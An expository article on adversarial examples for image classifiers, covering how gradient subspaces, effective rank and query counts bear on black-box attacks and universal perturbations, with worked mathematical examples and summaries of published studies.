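# Low-rank structure of input gradients and the dimensionality of adversarial subspaces

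## Gradients, perturbation budgets and queries

An image classifier is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a class such as "panda". For most trained classifiers, a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels is enough to change the class, even when a person can hardly see the difference. The right change depends on the classifier's input gradient, which lists how fast the classifier's error grows as each pixel value increases. A colour image of the usual size for these networks has about 150,000 pixel values, so gradients could in principle point in 150,000 independent directions. Measurements suggest that the gradients at many different images lie mostly within far fewer dimensions, so a matrix with one gradient per row has approximately low rank.

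This matters most for attackers who cannot access the classifier's internals. They have to find harmful directions by sending altered images and observing the outputs, and the number of images they need depends on how many directions they must search.

### Scores, loss and the input gradient

An image is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1. The input dimension $d$ is 784 for MNIST (28×28 grey images of handwritten digits), 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour images in ten classes) and 150,528 for the 224×224 colour images common in work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each colour pixel contributes three numbers, for red, green and blue.

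From $x$ the network computes one real number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns these into positive scores that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest score. A loss $L(x,y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. Training usually uses the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which is zero when the correct class's score $p_y$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. Attackers often use a difference of two scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest score minus the second largest, which is zero exactly on the decision boundary, where the top two classes tie. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), an early attack of this kind, takes logarithms of the scores first because a well-trained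 network often puts nearly all of its score on one class.

The input gradient $g=\nabla_x L(x,y)$ is the vector of the $d$ derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. (Training uses a different gradient, with respect to the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves.) For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+g\cdot\delta = L(x,y)+\|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta,$$

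where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $g$. A change of given length does most damage when it points along $g$, and a change at an angle gets only the fraction $\cos\theta$ of that effect. Much of what follows comes down to how large a cosine an attacker can afford.

### Budgets and kinds of access

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake although it resembles a valid input to a human. Resemblance is hard to formalise, so researchers cap the size of the perturbation $\delta$ and call the cap the budget, $\varepsilon$. The size is usually the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of $\delta$. Another common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best first-order move shifts every value by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down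 according to the sign of the gradient.

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives 4.0 as a typical ℓ2 budget for ImageNet. Spread evenly over a 299×299 colour image, that changes each value by about 0.008, or two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts a class the attacker chose beforehand.

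With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and the weights, and a single run of backpropagation (the algorithm that also computes gradients in training) gives all $d$ derivatives. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes a step along the gradient, moves the image back within the perturbation budget if the step exceeded it, and repeats. It often succeeds within a few steps.

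An attacker with black-box access can only submit images, and each submission is a query. In the score-based setting the model returns a vector of scores, from which the attacker can compute a loss. In the decision-based setting it returns only the label, which is much harder to use. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out that the label typically changes only when the image moves across or near the decision boundary, so a small probe anywhere else gives no information about direction. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands. An attacker may also have a surrogate, a second model for the same task whose gradients the attacker can compute, and use it to guess directions for the target model.

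The number of queries an attack needs depends on the image as well as on the attacker's access to the model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and found that images far from the decision boundary required more queries across methods.

### The price of a gradient

Scores alone are enough to estimate a gradient. Take a unit vector $v$ and a small step $h$. The directional derivative $g\cdot v$, the slope of the loss along $v$, is approximately

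$$\frac{L(x+hv,y)-L(x,y)}{h}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{L(x+hv,y)-L(x-hv,y)}{2h}.$$

These are the one-sided and two-sided finite differences. The one-sided error shrinks in proportion to $h$. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) bounds it by $Mh/2$, where $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change. For a sufficiently smooth loss, the two-sided error shrinks as $h^2$. However, scores have limited precision, so if $h$ is too small, the difference between two nearly equal scores is mostly rounding error. Attackers therefore tune $h$; Chen and colleagues used 0.0001.

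A directional derivative is a single number, so to get the whole gradient this way, the attacker sets $v$ to each of the $d$ pixel directions in turn. At two queries each, this takes $2d$ queries, or 301,056 for a 224×224 colour image. Chen and colleagues calculated 536,406 for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network that takes 299×299 images and so has $d=268{,}203$. One-sided differences all share the value at $x$, which brings this down to 268,204. The attack needs a new gradient each time it moves to another point, so a hundred steps on this network with two-sided differences take more than 50 million queries.

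An attacker can of course settle for less than the whole gradient. Suppose she picks $q$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$, orthonormal (mutually perpendicular and of length one), measures the slope along each, and combines the results into

$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{q}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i .$$

This is the projection of $g$ onto the space that the $q$ directions span. Cheng and colleagues show that nothing better is available from the same measurements, in the sense that the projection has the largest possible squared cosine with the true gradient. How large is it? The cosine between a vector and its own projection is the ratio of their lengths, so

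$$\cos^2(\hat g,g)=\frac{\|\hat g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}=\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\frac{g}{\|g\|}\cdot u_i\right)^2 .$$

We can extend the $q$ directions to a full orthogonal set of $d$. By Pythagoras, the $d$ squared terms add up to 1. Because the directions have a uniformly random orientation, every term has the same expected value, $1/d$. The squared cosine is the sum of the original $q$ terms, so its expected value is $q/d$.

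The same ratio appears in another form in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026), where the sum of a gradient's projections onto $s$ random directions in $n$ dimensions is on average $s/n$ times the gradient.

Random directions give a poor estimate of the gradient when $d=150{,}528$, unless very many are used. With a hundred directions, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.00066, so a typical cosine is about 0.026. A step along the estimate then raises the loss by about 2.6% as much as the same step along the true gradient. A thousand directions give a cosine of about 0.08, and a cosine of 0.5 requires 37,632 directions.

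The derivation holds for any gradient $g$, however structured, as long as the attacker draws directions uniformly from the whole space. Structure in the gradients helps only an attacker who uses it to choose the directions. If the attacker knew a $k$-dimensional subspace containing the gradient and drew directions inside it, the same argument would give $q/k$. With $k=1{,}000$ and a hundred directions, the squared cosine would be 0.1 instead of 0.00066. A single direction with cosine 0.3 to the gradient, perhaps from a surrogate, does as well as about 13,500 random ones.

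### Counting the directions in a set of gradients

To find out whether gradients share a small subspace, researchers collect them from many images, scale each to length one so that images with steep losses do not dominate, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $G$. Here is a toy case with three images of three pixels each:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8&0\\0.8&0.6&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular value decomposition of $G$ is $G=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of $V$ are orthonormal directions in pixel space, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0$. Each $\sigma_i^2$ is the sum, over all rows of $G$, of the squared component along $v_i$. The direction $v_1$ maximizes this sum, and each later $v_i$ maximizes it among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

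In the example, $v_1=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ lies midway between the top two rows. Each of them has a squared component of 0.98 along $v_1$ and the bottom row has none, so $\sigma_1^2=1.96$. The second direction is $v_2=(0,0,1)$, with $\sigma_2^2=1$. The third is $v_3=(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, along which the top two rows differ slightly, with $\sigma_3^2=0.04$. The squared singular values add up to 3, the number of rows. All three singular values (1.4, 1 and 0.2) are nonzero, so $G$ has rank 3, but the plane through $v_1$ and $v_2$ contains 2.96/3, or 98.7%, of the rows' total squared length.

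Rank in the strict sense is thus of little use for measured gradients, since the slightest noise makes every singular value positive. Effective rank is the general name for softer counts, and a common one is the participation ratio. With $\lambda_i=\sigma_i^2$,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

A flat spectrum of a hundred values all equal to 1 has a sum of 100 and a sum of squares of 100, so the ratio is $100^2/100=100$. If five values instead equal 18 and the other ninety-five share the remaining 10 equally, the sum is still 100, but the sum of squares rises to about 1,621 and the ratio falls to 6.2. The strict rank is 100 in both cases. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a soft lower bound on rank, since it falls to between $n-1$ and $n$ when one of $n$ equal values shrinks without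 vanishing.

Papers put different quantities into such a formula, and the choice matters. The toy matrix has a participation ratio of 1.86 if $\lambda_i$ is the squared singular value, and 2.25 if it is the singular value itself. Another measure, the exponential of the spectrum's entropy, gives 2.02; *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that this measure is never smaller than the participation ratio for the same $\lambda_i$. Some papers also subtract the average row first, which removes any direction that all the gradients share, though that direction may be what one hoped to detect. The number of images also limits the result, since five hundred gradients can span at most five hundred dimensions, whatever $d$ is.

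### Attacks that cost less than one gradient

Score-based attacks on large images need far fewer queries than the arithmetic above suggests. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Natural evolution strategies, an existing method that averages finite differences along random directions, needed an average of 1,735 queries under an ℓ∞ budget and 2,938 under an ℓ2 budget. Their own method, which reuses the previous gradient estimate and treats neighbouring pixels alike, needed 1,117 and 1,858. Against another network, VGG16, it averaged 370 under ℓ∞. These averages exclude images on which the attack failed (under ℓ2, 34.4% for the older method and 15.5% for the newer), so they somewhat understate the number of queries needed. But even 2,938 queries is about 1% of the number required to estimate a single gradient with one-sided differences.

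*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. It tries square patches of noise at random positions and keeps those that help. On ImageNet, it used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous ℓ∞ attack.

An attacker does not need an accurate gradient. Ilyas and colleagues gave a random 20% of the pixel values the correct gradient sign, set the other signs by coin toss, and took one ℓ∞ step of size 0.05. The network misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images, though it might have misclassified some of those under purely random signs as well. Such a sign vector has a cosine of about 0.2 with the fully correct one. Estimating a gradient to a cosine of 0.2 in 268,203 dimensions takes roughly 10,700 random directions, which already exceeds the query limit. Taking many small steps with worse estimates would not obviously require fewer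 queries. For smooth convex functions, the bound that Cheng and colleagues derive on the total number of queries grows with $d$ and does not depend on $q$, the number of directions per step. A classifier's loss is not convex, so the bound is only suggestive here.

One proposed reason that attacks need so few queries is that gradients occupy few directions, so the relevant dimension is some $k$ much smaller than $d$. Ilyas and colleagues found early evidence against the simplest version of this idea. They took the gradients of Inception-v3 at 5,000 ImageNet images and measured how much of their squared length the largest few components carry in the pixel basis, a wavelet basis and a basis from principal component analysis. A few components did not dominate in any of the three. This does not rule out a larger subspace that is still small relative to $d$. A subspace of 1,000 directions would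 be less than half a percent of the 268,203 available, and an attacker who knew it could still save a great many queries.

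## Five different things called dimension or rank

A small effective rank of the matrix $G$ would mean that gradients at different images share a low-dimensional subspace. Researchers also use "rank" and "dimension" for at least four other quantities, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another. Even for a linear classifier, these quantities range from 1 to nearly $d$.

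### Gradients from many inputs

Let $u(x)=g(x)/\|g(x)\|$ be the unit gradient at input $x$. The average of $uu^\top$ over inputs is a $d\times d$ matrix,

$$M=\mathbb{E}\left[u(x)\,u(x)^\top\right].$$

For $n$ images, $M$ equals $G^\top G/n$, so its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the squared singular values of $G$ divided by $n$, and they sum to 1. $R_{\text{grad}}$ is the effective rank of $M$ as measured by the participation ratio, which simplifies to $1/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. The top $k$ eigenvectors span the gradient subspace. Its captured share, $s=\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k$, is the average fraction of a unit gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace.

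Definitions differ between papers. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) uses boundary normals instead of gradients. A boundary normal is the unit vector perpendicular to the decision boundary at the point nearest an image. To first order, it is parallel to the gradient of the score difference. *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps gradients at their original lengths and counts how many eigenvalues make up 95% of the total.

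Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, call $M$ a covariance matrix, and in their experiments they subtract the average direction first. But their proof about the captured share needs $M$ without this subtraction. For a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere, subtracting the average would change the captured share from 1 to 0.

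The spread of the images themselves is a separate quantity. Cui and colleagues point out that images may vary a lot along a direction the classifier ignores.

### Quantities at a single input

The class-score Jacobian $J(x)$ is the $K\times d$ matrix whose rows are the gradients of the $K$ logits at $x$. Its rank, $R_J(x)$, is at most $K$, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for the usual ImageNet task. By the chain rule, any loss that depends on $x$ only through the logits has a gradient of the form $J(x)^\top v$, a weighted sum of those $K$ rows. If a two-class classifier has a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the class, $J$ has one row, and its rank is 1 wherever the gradient is not zero.

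The per-input adversarial dimension, $N_\perp(x)$, is the largest number of mutually orthogonal perturbations within the budget that each fool the model at $x$. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates it from the gradient at $x$ by counting orthogonal perturbations that each raise the loss, to first order, by a required amount.

### The region that belongs to a class

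Another quantity, $D_{\text{class}}$, describes the set of all inputs that a classifier assigns to a class with a score above some threshold. Unless this set is empty, its ordinary dimension is always $d$, because scores vary continuously and so any image above the threshold has a small neighbourhood of images that are also above it. The dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing a set is also a poor measure, because moving a single point slightly can change it, as Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) observe in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*

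Fort and colleagues use random cutting planes instead. Two flat subspaces of dimensions $m$ and $n$, placed at random in a $d$-dimensional space, generally meet if $m+n\ge d$. Fort and colleagues therefore choose a random $m$-dimensional plane through a training image from outside the target class and search the plane for an image that scores at least 50% for the target class. They estimate the dimension of the region of such images as $d-m$, where $m$ is the smallest plane dimension from which the search reliably succeeds.

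Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, follow gradients from random noise to images that score above 90%, then compute the participation ratio of those images' covariance matrix. Both methods give values close to $d$ for standard CIFAR-10 networks.

### A perturbation as a picture

A perturbation $\delta$ of a grey image with $h$ rows and $w$ columns of pixels is an $h\times w$ matrix (a colour image gives three). Its rank, $R_{\text{img}}(\delta)$, is at most the smaller of $h$ and $w$, which is 224 for a 224×224 image.

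An image's matrix rank has little to do with subspaces of pixel space. A pattern of horizontal stripes has rank 1 and a single bright diagonal line has rank 224, but each is one vector and spans one dimension. An image with one bright pixel also has rank 1, yet the 50,176 such images together span the whole space of 224×224 grey images. So even if every useful perturbation has low matrix rank, they need not share a small subspace. Shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way, and adjusting the classifier to match, can change $R_{\text{img}}$ completely without changing the other four quantities.

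### A linear classifier

For $f(x)=a\cdot x-b$ with a fixed vector $a$, the gradient is $a$ at every input, so both $R_J$ and $R_{\text{grad}}$ are 1. The two class regions are half-spaces. If pixel values are unbounded, a random line through any point on one side crosses to the other, so a one-dimensional cutting plane is enough and $D_{\text{class}}=d-1$.

The per-input adversarial dimension $N_\perp$ can nevertheless be large. Let $\rho$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary, and let $\alpha=\rho/\varepsilon$ be the distance-to-budget ratio. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ reaches the boundary if its cosine with the shortest path to it is at least $\alpha$. A counting lemma by Tramèr and colleagues then gives $N_\perp=\lfloor 1/\alpha^2\rfloor$, up to a maximum of $d$. For example, if the budget is ten times the distance to the boundary, $N_\perp$ is 100.

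A hundred perpendicular directions can all be adversarial even when the classifier responds to only one direction, the boundary normal. Each of the hundred has a cosine of 0.1 with the normal, and the squares of these cosines add up to 1. An attacker has to know the normal to construct them, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions reaches a cosine of 0.1 less than once in ten million tries.

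### A sphere

The function $f(x)=\|x\|^2-r^2$ is negative inside a sphere of radius $r$ and positive outside. Its gradient is $2x$, which points straight out from the centre. $R_J$ is 1 everywhere except at the centre, where the gradient vanishes. But the unit gradient is $x/\|x\|$, so if the inputs lie evenly in all directions around the centre, every eigenvalue of $M$ is $1/d$ and $R_{\text{grad}}=d$. (A finite sample would show less: a thousand inputs in 3,072 dimensions give a participation ratio of about 755.)

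The condition about even directions fails if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the sphere is centred at $x=0$, a black image, because all other images lie to one side of it. For images of independent, uniformly random pixels, about three quarters of each unit gradient's squared length then lies along the uniform grey direction. The participation ratio is about 1.8, but capturing 95% of the squared length takes about $0.8d$ directions, so two reasonable measures of effective rank differ by a factor of more than a thousand when $d=3{,}072$. Moving the sphere's centre to mid-grey brings the participation ratio back to about $d$.

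$N_\perp$ depends on which side of the sphere the input is on. Let $r=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, and place one input at radius 9.9 and another at 10.1, so that $\alpha=0.1$ for both. After a perturbation $\delta$, the squared radius is

$$\|x+\delta\|^2=\|x\|^2+2x\cdot\delta+\|\delta\|^2 .$$

An attacker starting from inside must raise the squared radius by 1.99. A step of length 1 in any direction contributes 1 through the last term, and the remaining 0.99 requires a cosine of 0.05 with the gradient. In a space of at least 400 dimensions, 400 orthogonal directions can have that cosine at once. An attacker starting from outside must lower the squared radius by 2.01. The last term still adds 1, so she needs a cosine of 0.149 with the inward direction, which at most 45 orthogonal directions can have. For the linear classifier with the same $\alpha$, the limit was 100.

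The ball inside the sphere also shows how $D_{\text{class}}$ depends on the method. The participation ratio of points drawn uniformly from the ball is $d$. For the cutting-plane method, consider a random $m$-dimensional plane through a starting point outside the ball, at distance $R$ from the centre. For large $d$, the squared distance from the centre to this plane is about $R^2(1-m/d)$, so the plane meets the ball once $m$ exceeds roughly $d(1-r^2/R^2)$. The cutting-plane dimension is therefore about $d(r/R)^2$, which is $d/4$ when $R=2r$. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the starting point and average over many starting points.

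### A function of a few projections

Let $f(x)=g(Ax)$, where $A$ is a fixed $k\times d$ matrix and $g$ is any smooth function of $k$ numbers. By the chain rule, the gradient is $A^\top\nabla g(Ax)$, a linear combination of the $k$ rows of $A$. Those rows are the same for every input, so $R_{\text{grad}}\le k$.

The class regions, by contrast, extend without limit along the $d-k$ directions that $A$ maps to zero. A random plane of dimension $k$ contains a point for every possible value of $Ax$, so $D_{\text{class}}$ is at least $d-k$. With $k=100$ and $d=3{,}072$, the gradients span at most 100 dimensions, while $D_{\text{class}}$ is at least 2,972. A near-full $D_{\text{class}}$ is therefore not evidence for or against a small gradient subspace, since the space outside a sphere also has $D_{\text{class}}=d-1$ when the search starts inside, even though a spherical boundary has no small gradient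 subspace.

Only functions of this form have gradients that all lie in $k$ dimensions. Cui and colleagues note that if every eigenvalue of the gradient matrix beyond the $k$-th is zero, the function does not change along the remaining directions and so depends only on $k$ projections. If those eigenvalues are small but not zero, some function of the $k$ projections approximates $f$ with a mean squared error of at most a constant times their sum. This error is averaged over the input distribution, so the approximation may be poor at unusual inputs.

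Some networks have this form by construction. In a fully connected network, the first layer computes $Ax$ (plus constants), with one row of $A$ per unit. One of Dohmatob and colleagues' test networks has 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, so its gradients span at most 100 dimensions whatever its weights are. The first layer of a convolutional network usually has more outputs than inputs, in which case this argument gives no useful bound.

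### Why a low Jacobian rank gives no shared subspace

At each input, the gradient of any loss lies in the row space of $J(x)$, which has at most $K$ dimensions. This bound does not limit how far the row space can turn as $x$ changes. On the sphere, the row space is a single line at every input, but together these lines span all $d$ dimensions. In general, the row spaces at $n$ images can span up to $nK$ dimensions, or $d$ if that is smaller. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the row spaces at 308 images could span all 3,072 input dimensions. With a thousand classes and 224×224 colour images, 151 images could be enough to span all 150,528 dimensions.

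The bound also holds for every differentiable classifier with $K$ outputs, trained or not, so it cannot explain anything particular to trained networks. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that each step of an attack stays within $K$ dimensions, but the next step starts from a new point with a new Jacobian, so the bound does not confine the whole attack on one image to $K$ dimensions. A shared subspace requires the row spaces of the Jacobians at different inputs to overlap, as they do when $f(x)=g(Ax)$. For a trained network, only measurements across inputs can establish this overlap.

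### What helps before the attacker knows the gradient

An attacker with black-box access has to choose her first directions without any information about the gradient at the current image. Of the five quantities, only $R_{\text{grad}}$ bears directly on this choice, because it describes a subspace that she might learn from other images or a surrogate model. Suppose she has a $k$-dimensional subspace with captured share $s$ and measures the slope along $q$ random orthonormal directions inside it. The expected squared cosine between her gradient estimate and the true gradient is then $sq/k$, compared with $q/d$ for directions drawn from the whole space. With $s=0.5$, $k=1{,}000$ and $d=150{,}528$, the subspace makes it about 75 times larger.

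The row space of $J(x)$ would be an excellent place for the attacker to search, but she can't find it without measuring gradients, which she doesn't have. Similarly, a large $N_\perp(x)$ means that many directions would work at $x$, but it doesn't identify any of them.

Curvature can make a fixed direction effective even when gradients share no subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if one class region is a ball and inputs are uniformly distributed inside it, a long enough step in any fixed direction moves most of them out. For $d=3{,}072$ and a step one tenth of the radius, their bound guarantees that at least 97.8% of inputs leave the ball, although $R_{\text{grad}}=d$. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, where almost any step of that length leads outward. The same geometry makes it harder for an attacker who starts outside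 the ball to get in, since a step at right angles to the gradient takes her further away.

The table gives the values for all three functions. It uses a single score, cutting planes for $D_{\text{class}}$, and the shortest perturbation to the boundary for $R_{\text{img}}$.

| Symbol | Definition | Measured on | Linear, $a\cdot x-b$ | Sphere, $\|x\|^2-r^2$ | Projections, $g(Ax)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
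| $R_{\text{grad}}$ | Participation ratio of unit gradients | Many inputs | 1 | $d$, if inputs lie evenly around the centre | At most $k$ |
| $R_J(x)$ | Rank of the class-score Jacobian | One input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $N_\perp(x)$ | Number of orthogonal perturbations within the budget that each fool the model | One input and a budget | $\lfloor1/\alpha^2\rfloor$, at most $d$; 100 for $\alpha=0.1$ | 400 from inside, 45 from outside, in the example with $\alpha=0.1$ | Depends on $\alpha$ and curvature; can exceed $k$ |
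| $D_{\text{class}}$ | Dimension of the region assigned to a class | One class | $d-1$ | About $d(r/R)^2$ for the inside, $d-1$ for the outside | At least $d-k$ |
| $R_{\text{img}}(\delta)$ | Matrix rank of a perturbation viewed as an image | One perturbation | Rank of $a$ as an image | Rank of $x$ as an image | Depends on $A$ and $g$; at most the shorter side of the image |

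## Singular values of boundary normals and gradients across images

The first evidence that gradients at different images share directions came from universal perturbations, which are fixed vectors that each change the predicted class of most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built such vectors for six ImageNet networks, then examined boundary normals to find out why the vectors exist.

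### One perturbation for most images

The construction starts with $v=0$ and 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and takes the images in turn. Whenever the network still gives $x_i+v$ the same label as $x_i$, an attack called DeepFool estimates the shortest extra step $\Delta v_i$ that takes $x_i+v$ to the decision boundary. The update is

$$v\leftarrow P(v+\Delta v_i),$$

where $P$ replaces any vector outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. The algorithm makes further passes over the images until $v$ fools a chosen share of them.

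Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 or an ℓ∞ norm of 10. The average norms they give for an ImageNet image, about 50,000 and 250, show that these budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the budgets are 7.8 and 0.04. An ℓ2 norm of 2,000, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each value by about five steps out of 255. That is roughly twice the budget that Ilyas and colleagues call typical.

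With the ℓ2 budget, the universal perturbations fooled the networks on between 82.0% (GoogLeNet) and 90.3% (VGG-16) of the 50,000 validation images, none of which were used to compute the perturbations. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, one for every two classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" compared the universal perturbation for CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, with other vectors of the same norm. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled 85% of validation images and a random vector fooled 10%. The adversarial perturbation of a single random image and the sum of the adversarial perturbations of all the training images both fooled far fewer images than the universal one. The paper also estimated that a random vector would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool most images. This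 estimate is $\sqrt d$ times the distance to the boundary, so the typical boundary distance $\rho$ is about 50, and the distance-to-budget ratio $\alpha$ is about 0.026.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" argues that if the boundary's orientations near different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one. The ball in the previous section fits this argument, since a random direction works there as well as any other. For CaffeNet, the universal perturbation fools the network on 85% of images and a random one on only 10%, so the difference must come from something that favours particular directions.

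### The boundary normals of CaffeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed boundary normals at $n$ validation images, made them the columns of a matrix $N$, and plotted its singular values beside those of a matrix with random unit columns. The singular values of $N$ decay much faster than those of the random matrix. From this they infer that a subspace of some dimension $d'\ll d$ contains most of the normals. They do not state $n$ in the text, and they report neither an effective rank nor the share of the normals that the subspace captures.

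For a matrix of 1,000 random unit vectors in 150,528 dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts singular values between about 0.92 and 1.08, which is an almost flat curve. Nearly any correlation among the normals would produce a steeper one. Comparing the normals with random vectors therefore shows that the normals are correlated, but not how few directions would contain them.

In a second, more informative test, adding a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors to images that had not contributed to $N$ fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The singular vectors therefore carry over to new images, even though 100 directions are less than 0.07% of the available dimensions.

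The 38% fooling rate is weak evidence about how much of each normal lies in the span, as a rough model shows. Suppose that boundaries are flat and every image has $\alpha=0.026$. A perturbation of length 2,000 then succeeds if its cosine with the normal is at least 0.026. For a random vector in a 100-dimensional subspace that captures a share $s$ of every normal's squared length, the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt s/10$. The model gives a fooling rate of 40% for $s=1$, 36% for $s=0.5$ and 30% for $s=0.25$, so the rate hardly distinguishes a subspace that contains every normal from one that captures a quarter of their squared length. Real images also vary in their distance to the boundary, which the model ignores (it predicts that a random vector from the whole space would fool almost none of them), so the 38% can't be converted into a value of $s$. It is quite possible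 that most of each normal lies outside the 100 directions.

The singular values also don't depend on the signs of the normals. Two images with opposite normals, $\eta$ and $-\eta$, contribute equally to the same singular value, but a step that moves one image toward its boundary moves the other away. In the flat model, a random vector therefore fools at most half the images on average. To fool 85%, the universal perturbation must either move most images toward their boundaries with the same sign or push some across other boundaries, and a network with 1,000 classes has many. On GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation moved most images into a few dominant classes, which suggests some agreement in sign. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guess that these classes occupy large regions of image space.

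### Top singular vectors from a few dozen images

If many normals share a leading direction, a small sample of images should be enough to find it. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) built universal perturbations from just 64 images in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, though they worked with hidden layers instead of boundary normals.

Let $f_i(x)$ be the outputs of the network's $i$-th layer and $J_i(x)$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the layer's outputs by about $J_i(x)\delta$. Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the perturbation that disturbs the layer most over a whole batch of images:

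$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p=1}\ \sum_j\|J_i(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q .$$

If the matrix $A$ stacks all the $J_i(x_j)$ vertically, the sum equals $\|A\delta\|_q^q$. Its maximiser is the $(p,q)$-singular vector of $A$, which is the ordinary top singular vector when $p=q=2$. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose $p=\infty$ to suit an ℓ∞ budget and mostly used $q=10$ as a smooth approximation to the largest change in any single output.

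For an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, $A$ would take up roughly 30 terabytes. The power method avoids storing it, because it needs only the products of $A$ and $A^\top$ with vectors, which automatic differentiation can supply. In the ordinary case, the method multiplies a starting vector by $A^\top A$ again and again and rescales it each time. Each round multiplies the component along the $i$-th singular vector by $\sigma_i^2$, so the top component soon outgrows the rest. The general update is

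$$\delta\leftarrow\psi_{p'}\!\left(A^\top\psi_q(A\delta)\right),\qquad \psi_r(z)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,|z|^{r-1},$$

with $\psi_r$ acting on each entry separately and $1/p+1/p'=1$, followed by rescaling to $\|\delta\|_p=1$. For $p=\infty$ we have $p'=1$, and $\psi_1$ keeps only the signs. Every pixel value then changes by the full budget, up or down.

With perturbations of ℓ∞ norm 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, the best layers gave fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50 over the 50,000 validation images. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19. Khrulkov and Oseledets also ran the 2016 algorithm on 128 images, and it reached about 20%. *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that also uses few images, but applies to attacks in general.

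This is good evidence for a shared leading direction but little evidence about rank, because the power method returns only the largest singular value. That value also predicts the fooling rate poorly. On VGG-19, a layer with a singular value of 785 gave the 60% fooling rate, while another with 1,275 gave 33%. Presumably, some large changes in a layer's outputs have little effect on later layers.

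The perturbation made for VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 more often (60%) than VGG-16's own perturbation did (52%). Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that their perturbations act as edge-like noise, which would disturb any network that detects edges. If they are right, some of the shared structure comes from low-level features common to most image networks. In that case, a random vector with unrelated pixel values is a weak control, and random patterns with edges would have been stricter.

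Khrulkov and Oseledets computed universal perturbations from hidden-layer Jacobians, not unit gradients, and with $p=\infty$ their solution is not an ordinary eigenvector. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore read this work loosely when they cite it as showing that the top eigenvector of the unit-gradient matrix $M$ makes a state-of-the-art universal perturbation.

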